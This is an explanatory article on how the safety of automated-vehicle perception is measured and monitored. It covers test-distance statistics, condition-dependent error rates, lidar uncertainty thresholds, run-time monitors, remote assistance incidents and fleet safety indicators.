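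The test distances become impractical when the harm is rare and severe. The research organisation RAND gives a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on US roads in 2013, or about one death per 148 million km. To show at δ = 0.05 that automated cars are at least as safe, they would have to drive 442 million km without a death. A hundred test cars averaging 40 km/h day and night would need more than 12 years to cover that distance.

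Annex C also offers a way to shorten the test drive, because not every mistaken intervention causes a collision. Suppose another car is close behind in 10% of cases, and its driver reacts too late in 10% of those. If the developer accepts one collision in 4 million km, the brake may then intervene by mistake once in 40,000 km, and the test drive shortens to 120,000 km. But the safety argument then depends on both percentages being right. If both are actually 20%, collisions are four times as frequent as the developer thinks. Fog could raise both, since it changes how drivers follow and react.

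### An error rate belongs to a mix of conditions

A detector's overall error rate depends on the conditions in which engineers measure it. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, write it as a weighted sum:

overall error rate = sum over all conditions of (error rate in the condition × share of driving in the condition)

The conditions must not overlap and must together cover all driving. Salay and colleagues ensure this with a "nominal" category for driving under none of the listed conditions. An unlisted condition falls into this category and raises the error rate there. The sum therefore remains correct even if the list is incomplete, as long as the nominal test data contain the unlisted condition as often as real traffic does.

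The shares can come from other sources than the test drives, such as weather bureaus for rain and sales statistics for the colours of cars. Suppose a detector may miss 1% of pedestrians overall, and that it rains during 10% of the test drives:

| | Miss rate | Share of encounters in the test | Share of encounters in a wetter city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.5% | 90% | 80% |
| Rain | 4% | 10% | 20% |
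| **Overall miss rate** | | **0.85%** | **1.2%** |

With the same software, the detector meets its target in the test but misses it in the wetter city. A rainy winter in the original city could also cause it to miss the target.

Developers can avoid this by requiring the detector to meet the 1% limit in every condition separately. The overall rate then stays within the limit whatever the mix of conditions, as long as the driving within each condition resembles the test data for it. That resemblance is not guaranteed, because a condition such as "rain" is itself a mixture of drizzle and downpours.

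Setting a separate limit for each condition also requires more data. With ten conditions and a total error probability of 5%, each condition gets 0.5% and needs 528 independent tests without a miss, or 5,280 in all. A developer can run that many tests for rain and night, but not for millions of combinations of conditions.

Salay and colleagues estimate each error rate from test data and add a margin for sampling error. Their formula makes the margin zero if the detector makes no errors, even on a small test set. The zero-failure bound is safer in that case. With 300 tests and no errors, it supports a claim that the error rate is at most 1% at δ = 0.05.

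Salay and colleagues also reserve part of the accepted risk for hazards the analysis missed. As a possible basis for this share, they mention a US catalogue of pre-crash scenarios that accounts for 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, leaving 0.6%. They acknowledge that this assumes crash data from human drivers apply to automated vehicles, so the real remainder could be much larger.

### A lidar detector in the rain

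In October 2026, Milin Patel and Rolf Jung of Kempten University of Applied Sciences published *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, which reports an experiment on what happens to a performance target when conditions change. They trained four lidar networks of the same design from different random starting points, and counted a car as detected only if at least three of the four found it. They scored the uncertainty of each detection in two ways. One score measures how much the networks' estimates of the car's position and size differ, and the other measures how uncertain it is that there is a car at all. The software rejects any detection whose score is above a threshold.

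The target caps the share of wrong detections among those the software accepts, averaged over frames. A detection is wrong if, for example, there is no car in the box or the box is badly placed. Patel and Jung set limits of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% before they computed any results. They added looser limits of 5% and 10% to see when the data would be enough for an answer.

They chose each threshold on data from one condition, using a method that keeps the error share within the limit with 95% probability for data of the same kind. Then they applied the threshold unchanged to another condition. They did this in both directions between near and far cars, clear weather and rain, and the KITTI and nuScenes datasets. Each dataset had its own set of networks, so the switch between datasets tested whether a threshold chosen for one detector suits another.

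The data could show that the target was met in the new condition, that it was exceeded, or neither. No threshold passed at the two strictest limits. The other three limits, combined with eight transfers, two scores and five random divisions of the data, give 240 outcomes.

Counted by frame, 168 of the 240 outcomes were decided one way or the other. At the 1% limit, only one transfer exceeded the target in all five divisions of the data, the one from nuScenes to KITTI with the score for position and size. Rain caused clear failures only at the looser limits. The table shows a threshold that Patel and Jung chose in clear weather at the 10% limit, using the score for whether a car exists:

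| | Clear weather | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong detections among all detections | 33% | 42% |
| Wrong detections among accepted ones, averaged over frames | 9% | 17% |
| Wrong detections among accepted ones, all frames together | 12% | 17% |
| Separation score (AUROC) | 0.844 | 0.856 |

Researchers usually report the separation score, which measures how well the uncertainty score distinguishes wrong detections from correct ones. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The separation score rose slightly in the rain, so a developer who looked only at this number would have seen no problem.

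The explanation is mostly that the ratio of wrong to correct detections was higher in rain, at almost three to four, than in clear weather, at about one to two. If the threshold accepts the same fraction of each kind as before, this change alone raises the share of wrong detections among accepted ones from 12% to about 17%. The separation score does not reflect this because it does not depend on the numbers of wrong and correct detections. The average over frames rose more sharply because the wrong detections were also spread differently over the frames.

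Patel and Jung do not claim that rain caused the change. Their rain data come from only 24 recordings, which also differ from the clear-weather ones in location and traffic.

A threshold could also meet the target and be useless. Thresholds that still met the 1% limit after a transfer passed at most 29% of the networks' correct car detections to the planner. Even a threshold that rejects every detection meets the target, because a frame without accepted detections counts as having no errors. Patel and Jung therefore call for a second target that limits missed objects.

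### Why frames are not independent tests

The 168 decided outcomes depend on treating each frame as an independent test. When Patel and Jung instead treated each continuous recording as one test, only 5 of the 240 outcomes were decided. All five were on nuScenes at the 10% limit, and all met the target. At the target limits, neither dataset had enough recordings to decide any outcome.

The zero-failure bound predicts this. At the 1% limit, developers need 299 independent recordings to choose a threshold and another 368 to test it, but the validation sets contain 150 nuScenes recordings and 45 KITTI drives. Each part of the data had 9 to 12 recordings for rain. Even 12 recordings without an error would show only that the error rate is below about 22%.

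Annotated frames in nuScenes are half a second apart, so a 20-second recording has about 40. They show mostly the same cars from nearly the same place, on the same road in the same weather. If a reflection from a wet lorry creates a phantom car in one frame, it will probably do so in the next. If the recording has no such lorry, 40 frames without an error give little more evidence about that risk than one frame does.

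Suppose, as an extreme case, that a detector fails in every frame of one recording in ten and in no frame of the others. Its error rate is 10%, ten times the 1% limit. Eight recordings contain 320 frames, more than the 299 that the bound requires, but the probability that all eight are free of errors is 0.9⁸, or 43%. An engineer who counts frames believes that a detector that exceeds the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing, when this one has a 43% chance.

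Real recordings lie somewhere between this case and full independence, and Patel and Jung did not measure where. Even whole recordings may be related, because some nuScenes recordings come from the same drive. The 667 recordings a developer needs for one condition at the 1% limit amount to less than four hours of driving, but the developer would have to collect them on hundreds of separate occasions to ensure they were independent. For rain, this could take a year or more in a dry city.

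Road tests measured in kilometres have the same problem. A million kilometres on one commuter route is weaker evidence than a million spread over a whole country, although the formula gives the same result for both.

### Many rare surprises

Developers use test drives to find and fix problems as well as to measure risk. How much the fixes help depends on how the risk is distributed. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, illustrates this with two imaginary cars that each meet an unsafe surprise once in a million miles and drive a billion miles in testing.

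| | Car 1 | Car 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| How often each kind occurs | once in 100 million miles | once in 100 billion miles |
| Kinds seen in a billion miles | all, about ten times each | about 1% |
| Distance between surprises after fixing those seen | very long | 1.01 million miles |

The second car's risk has a heavy tail, meaning that much of it comes from a very large number of rare events. Fixing about a thousand problems would cost its developers an enormous amount and make the car about 1% safer. The abstract of Koopman's position paper, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), concludes that a heavy tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety with a "simplistic drive/fail/fix development process".

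Developers can measure the risk even when the tail is heavy. Both cars have about a thousand surprises in the billion miles, so the test gives the right rate for each. If the rate is acceptable, it does not matter that the surprises are all different. If it is too high, the developers of the second car cannot lower it by working through the test log.

Developers can also tell from the log which kind of car they have, because nearly every surprise recurs in the first car and nearly all occur only once in the second. As a rule of thumb, the share of surprises that occur once in the log is about the share of the risk that comes from kinds not yet seen. This rule works only if engineers can tell when two surprises are of the same kind. If they file every missed pedestrian under "missed pedestrian", the tail disappears from their records but the car is no safer. If they treat every picture as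 unique, every surprise is in the tail. Where a network fails erratically, neither grouping is obviously right.

Koopman's numbers are hypothetical, and the question mark in the slide title "Heavy Tail Distribution(?)" suggests that Koopman had not settled whether surprises on real roads are distributed this way. The recalls after flooding and smoke show that surprises still occur after many miles of driving, but not how many kinds remain.

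### Starting from what engineers already believe

The zero-failure bound leaves out everything engineers knew before the test. It is also based on how likely a bad system is to pass, whereas developers would rather know how likely a system that has passed is to be good. A Bayesian calculation can give that probability if the engineers first state how probable they consider each possible error rate. The test results then update these starting probabilities, which are called the prior.

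The choice of prior can shorten a test without adding evidence. ISO's distance formula matches a flat prior, which treats all rates alike. Betschinske and colleagues discuss another common choice, Jeffreys' prior, which gives more weight to rates near zero. For the emergency brake, it reduces the test distance from 12 million to 7.7 million km. They recommend the flat prior until there is an accepted method for including other knowledge.

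Conservative Bayesian inference tries to prevent convenient choices. As *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains, the engineers state only the part of the prior that they can defend, and the method then uses the least favourable prior that is consistent with it. Suppose they have some degree of confidence, from design reviews and earlier tests, that the error rate is at most 1 in 10,000. They now want 95% confidence that it is at most 1 in 100. The least favourable prior puts the rest of the probability just above 1 in 100, which gives these numbers of error-free tests:

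| Confidence before the test that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000 | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 76 |
| 50% | 296 |
| 10% | 517 |

Good prior evidence therefore saves a lot of testing, but only if the 90% is justified. It is hard to see what, other than more testing, could justify it for a neural network that may fail on pictures nobody can describe.

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found two ways in which even this cautious method can be too optimistic. They consider a safety monitor that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes, so it can err by intervening needlessly or by failing to intervene when it should. If the log records an error but not its kind, the usual calculation gives a moderate number of further successes needed to restore the lost confidence. When they included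 the kind of error, that number was about a thousand times larger in one setting, and in another no number of further successes was enough. In the second setting, the engineers had thought it possible that the monitor never makes one of the two errors, so a single error of that kind greatly reduced their confidence.

The second problem is that tests may not be independent. When Salako and Muhammad allowed some doubt about independence, confidence first rose with each error-free test and then fell, eventually to zero. A very long run without errors may mean only that the car stayed in easy conditions. Their calculations are for the worst case, and they do not convert them into kilometres or accidents. Like the lidar experiment, the calculations show that assuming independence can make evidence look much stronger than it is.

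### Simulation and redundancy

Simulators can produce dangerous situations far more often than roads do. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) used importance sampling, which selects difficult cases more often than they occur and then corrects for this. If rain at dusk makes up 1% of driving but 50% of the simulated cases, each failure in those conditions counts as one-fiftieth of a failure. The method was 2 to 20 times faster than drawing cases at random.

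The correction requires engineers to know how common each condition is, so a condition missing from the simulator gets no weight. The result is a precise estimate of the risk from the included conditions only. Betschinske and colleagues add that scenario tests assume the car's behaviour changes smoothly between tested values, and that researchers have shown this does not hold in general. For example, a detector might miss a pedestrian at fog level 3 but find them at levels 2 and 4.

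Near misses are another possible source of evidence, because they are much more frequent than collisions. Engineers can fit a statistical curve to the closest encounters and extend it to estimate how often the distance would shrink to zero. In studies that Betschinske and colleagues review, these estimates agreed with traffic statistics and needed far less driving than the zero-failure test, but they depended strongly on how the researchers measured closeness. The method also assumes that collisions are more extreme versions of near misses, but a car that does not see a pedestrian at all may hit them without having had any close calls before.

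Annex C also allows developers to test redundant sensors separately. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss one obstacle in 1,000, and the car fails only if both miss the same one. If their errors are independent, this happens once in a million encounters, and developers would need about 3,000 error-free tests per sensor to support that figure, instead of 3 million for the pair. But if heavy snow makes both sensors miss the same obstacle once in 10,000 encounters, each sensor's own miss rate would barely change, while the car would fail a hundred times as often as the developers calculated. Independence is again the critical assumption, and it is most likely to be false because of an unlisted condition that affects both sensors.

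### Evidence for software that keeps changing

All of these methods measure one version of the software. In a mailing-list post, Koopman (2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*) warns that any software update or change in the surroundings may invalidate earlier experience. A fleet of 1,000 robotaxis, each driving 300 km a day, would cover the 12 million km for the emergency brake in 40 days but would need four years for the 442 million km without a death. A company that updates its software every week would never finish either test on a single version.

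Developers can replay old recordings through the new software, which avoids much of the repeated driving if the sensors stay the same. They can also argue that the new version is at least as safe as the old one and carry the earlier evidence over. Salako and Muhammad cite research that extends conservative Bayesian inference in this way. But retraining can give a network new weaknesses, so the developer has to support that claim with new tests. For the most severe accidents, those tests again cover too few kilometres.

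## What can be done in operation about conditions nobody listed?

After release, the car has to handle conditions that testing missed. Software can monitor for signs of trouble while the car drives, and the car can slow down, stop or request human help. The company can also look for patterns across its fleet.

### Noticing the edge of the ODD

Developers can exclude conditions they have not tested from the operational design domain (ODD), but then something has to detect when those conditions arise. Sometimes the information comes from outside the car, as with the weather limits and map changes that Waymo introduced after the flood incident. All the affected cars had them by the end of the same day, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026). A weather service can report heavy rain over a city, but not smoke drifting across one street.

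A car in operation depends on its own sensors to detect conditions nobody listed. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) warns that software for detecting an exit from the operational design domain (ODD) will also make errors if it relies on machine learning. For example, in the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's software for detecting poor visibility did not recognise common conditions such as glare.

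Designers would also need training examples of all the ways a car can leave its ODD, and listing these has the same problem as listing triggering conditions. A designer who excludes snow, fog and floods from the ODD can collect pictures of all three, but the car may still not recognise smoke from a burning building as a reason to stop.

### Looking for unfamiliar inputs

A run-time monitor is software that checks the perception system while the car drives. One type looks for inputs unlike the training data, so it does not need a list of conditions. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) uses a large general-purpose network to turn each camera picture into a string of numbers. The simplest monitor calculates the average similarity between these numbers and those of the training pictures, and raises an alarm if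 it is below a threshold. When the researchers discarded the pictures that their monitors rated least like the training data, a segmentation network did notably better on the rest.

Researchers often compare such monitors at a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar pictures. On a camera that takes 30 pictures a second, a monitor with this threshold would raise 1.5 false alarms a second on ordinary roads. To reduce these, a carmaker would have to combine alarms over time or loosen the threshold, and would then miss more unfamiliar pictures.

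The network may also represent some unfamiliar objects much like familiar ones. *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (Dietterich, 2025) describes a network trained on six classes of picture and then given pictures from four new ones. It placed many of the new pictures among the known classes, where a monitor cannot pick them out. The National Academies explain that networks learn only the features their training task requires. If a new kind of vehicle differs from known ones in a feature that never varied in training, the monitor may not detect the difference. Dietterich concludes that no method can be guaranteed to detect all novelty.

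### Predicting missed objects

Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, built a monitor that looks for a lidar detector's mistakes instead of unfamiliar scenes. It estimates whether the detector has just missed a road user in an area 50 metres long and 11 metres wide in front of the car, using the detector's internal signals over four frames, half a second apart. They trained it on nuScenes recordings in which they knew what the detector had missed, and tested it on 6,019 frames from other recordings. The detector had missed at least one road user in 15% of these frames.

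| Frames with a miss that the monitor catches | Good frames with a false alarm | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 27% |
| 80% | 50% | 22% |
| 90% | 64% | 20% |
| 95% | 76% | 18% |

The last column can be calculated from the other two and the 15% share of frames with a miss. At the strictest setting in the table, an alarm raises the probability of a miss only from 15% to 18%. The absence of an alarm lowers it to about 4%, but this happens in only about a fifth of frames.

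The detector's own confidence was worse than chance at identifying frames with a missed road user. Yatbaz and colleagues think this is because those frames tend to contain more objects, so at least one is likely to get a high score. They present the monitor as an additional signal that needs little computation, not as a standalone safety mechanism. The monitor also counts every missed road user in the area, whether or not the car was going to hit them.

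Another type of monitor compares results from two sensors. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a Volkswagen ID.3 test car in which one network processes lidar data and another processes camera images. If their results disagree, the monitor triggers a fallback response, and the car can record the scene for retraining. This catches a pedestrian whom only one sensor misses, but not one whom both miss, for example in heavy snow.

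Software can also discard low-confidence detections, but in Patel and Jung's lidar experiment a strict threshold discarded most of the correct ones too. The planner could treat rejected detections as unidentified obstacles, but the car would then brake for some obstacles that do not exist.

### Failures that look ordinary

If a detector fails on a street picture with slight noise, a monitor for unfamiliar inputs will probably miss the failure, because the picture resembles the training pictures in almost every way.

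Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, tested something close to this, though with everyday photographs instead of driving data. They ran the detector YOLOv8 on 2,693 photographs of people, and monitors had to find the ones in which it had missed someone. Three monitors that measure unfamiliarity did barely better than chance on these everyday photographs, with AUROC scores between 0.525 and 0.543 (chance is 0.5). Two of the three did better, at 0.66 and 0.69, on sketches, paintings, bad-weather pictures and other unusual images.

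Zimmermann and colleagues did much better with a monitor that they trained on tens of thousands of photographs labelled by whether the detector had missed anyone. It scored 0.929 on ordinary photographs. They set its threshold to reject about 5% of the photographs in which the detector had missed no one. The detector found 64.3% of the people in all the photographs and 84.5% of the people in the photographs the monitor accepted. In rain, snow or fog, the share rose only from 66.1% to 71.4%. The monitor also needs a second large network, and they have not yet measured the delay this causes.

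A monitor that has learned from many examples can therefore predict some failures on ordinary pictures. But many of these misses probably have visible causes, such as people who appear small or are partly hidden. The result does not show that a monitor could predict when a detector will miss a pedestrian at fog level 3 whom it found at level 2.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj provide some evidence that the effects of slight image changes can be detected. They treated a change in their driving model's explanation as an alarm. With mild camera noise, the alarm caught 78.7% of the plans that deviated by more than 5 m from the plan for the clean image (not necessarily a dangerous amount), and it gave a false alarm for 4.1% of the others. However, the alarm needs a clean copy of the noisy picture for comparison, which a car on the road does not have. It also missed more deviations when the images were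 badly degraded. The researchers suspect that the model then falls back on likely-sounding sentences that have little to do with the picture.

Training a model to be uncertain about unfamiliar inputs often makes it perform worse when its inputs change mildly, according to *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025). A developer who wants the network to work in light fog and also to report light fog as unusual therefore has two conflicting goals. Using a separate monitor to report unusual conditions avoids some of this conflict.

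The available evidence suggests that monitors for unfamiliar inputs are weakest on ordinary-looking failures. It is not yet known whether the same is true of monitors trained on past failures. Researchers could find out by giving such a monitor nearly identical pictures, some of which the detector handles and some of which it fails on, and counting how often the monitor correctly flags the failures.

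### Slowing down and stopping

An alarm helps only if the car then does something safer. The National Academies recommend responses that also gather information. If the car cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, it can slow down as it approaches, which gives the camera a better view, and at night it can turn up its headlights. If the alarm was false, the car loses a few seconds.

Stopping is riskier. *Automated Vehicle Safety Update for 2021* (Koopman, 2021) mentions a low-speed shuttle in Ohio where a false alarm triggered an emergency stop that injured a passenger in 2020. A car that stops in its lane can also cause a collision, so UL's example of the developer who excludes snow includes evidence that such stops will be rare.

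The car's response therefore has to suit the reliability of the alarm. If the monitor that Yatbaz and colleagues tested were set to catch 80% of misses, it would raise a false alarm in half of all good frames. A car that stopped at every alarm would be unusable, and one that slowed down instead would drive slowly almost everywhere.

### Asking a person

Robotaxis can also send questions to a remote assistant, a person in an office who sees data from the car. In the 2026 essay on edge cases, Koopman argues that this has become the industry's real answer to novel situations. People can often work out what to do when they see something new. Koopman has no objection to remote assistants, but thinks that four things must go right:

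1. The car has to know when to ask. Koopman considers this far from solved, because machine learning tends to be overconfident in exactly the situations it was not trained for.
2. The assistant has to understand the situation. A live picture may not be enough to tell whether a person lying on the road has tripped or been hit.
3. The assistant needs enough time and control to resolve it. Understanding a complex scene can take tens of seconds, and company policy may not allow the assistant to move the car.
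4. The assistant has to give the right answer, because the car often has no way of recognising a wrong one.

In Koopman's 2026 slides, *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance*, the first step includes reducing risk, for example by slowing down, before calling for help.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes a more limited role for its remote assistants. They answer specific requests rather than watching the cars continuously, and the driving system can reject their advice. In February 2026 about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Only a US-based team that handles crashes and other incidents can move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

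Seven companies answered questions for *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the office of US Senator Edward J. Markey. All seven claimed that their systems would ignore dangerous advice from remote assistants, but refused to disclose how often those assistants intervene. The senator's office also criticises signal delays, which averaged between 100 and 300 milliseconds one way. A delay of a quarter of a second matters little when the car has already stopped, because a person needs much longer to understand the scene, but a car moving at 50 km/h travels 3.5 metres during the delay.

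An incident in Austin, Texas, casts doubt on the claim about dangerous advice. On 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing. The car asked an assistant, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) from the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Nobody was hurt, and five other vehicles also passed the bus. The car did the difficult part correctly by stopping and asking, but it did not reject the wrong answer.

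A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 exposed a different weakness. Waymo had planned for a dark traffic light, but not for hundreds of its cars meeting dark lights on the same evening. Waymo (2026) told the state's utilities commission that its cars treat dark lights as four-way stops but sometimes ask an assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed. At about 5 pm requests rose far above normal, and some cars stood at dark junctions waiting for an answer. Waymo suspended its service an hour later. Between noon and 11 pm its cars in the affected area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, though some were due to traffic or other causes.

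In both incidents the cars requested help. But nothing prompts a car to request help when it has missed a pedestrian completely, unless a monitor raises an alarm, and some monitors detect hardly any ordinary-looking failures. Outsiders also cannot judge whether cars request help often enough while companies keep the number of requests secret.

### Watching the fleet

Clause 13 of ISO 21448 requires the developer to watch for hazards that the earlier analysis missed, evaluate them, and act if the risk is no longer acceptable. A failure on the road can turn an unknown hazardous scenario into a known one, which the developer can then analyse like any other.

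UL 4600 connects this work to the safety case through safety performance indicators. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines an indicator as a measured quantity with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the developer has to revise the argument. A measure of how smoothly a car corners is a safety performance indicator only if a safety claim depends on it.

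Suppose a company claims that its cars fail to brake for a pedestrian at most once in 100 million km. At four million miles a week, roughly what Waymo's fleet drives, its cars would cover that distance in about 15 weeks. One or two incidents in that time would not disprove the claim, because at the claimed rate chance alone would produce two or more in 26% of such periods. Four or more would occur in only 2%, so the company sets the threshold at four.

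Engineers investigate every incident and add any triggering condition they find to the list. After the fourth incident, the company treats the claim as false, even if nobody has found a common cause. It might then reduce speeds or suspend service in the areas or at the times of day in which the incidents occurred, until it has new evidence to support a revised claim.

The indicator works without a list of conditions, but it is slow. If the cars fail three times as often as claimed, the chance of reaching four incidents in 100 million km is only 35%. Companies can get earlier warnings by counting more frequent events, such as one sensor missing a pedestrian that another detects, but they then have to justify the link between those events and accidents. After the power cut, Waymo added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights, so that staff can respond sooner.

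Every such count includes only events that someone or something notices. Dietterich gives the example of a pedestrian who sees a car coming and jumps out of the way. The car's software calculates that it kept the required distance of two metres and records no problem. To count this as a near miss, the software would have to work out what would have happened if the pedestrian had not jumped, which Dietterich suggests as a topic for a doctoral thesis. The software cannot do this if the detector never saw the pedestrian.
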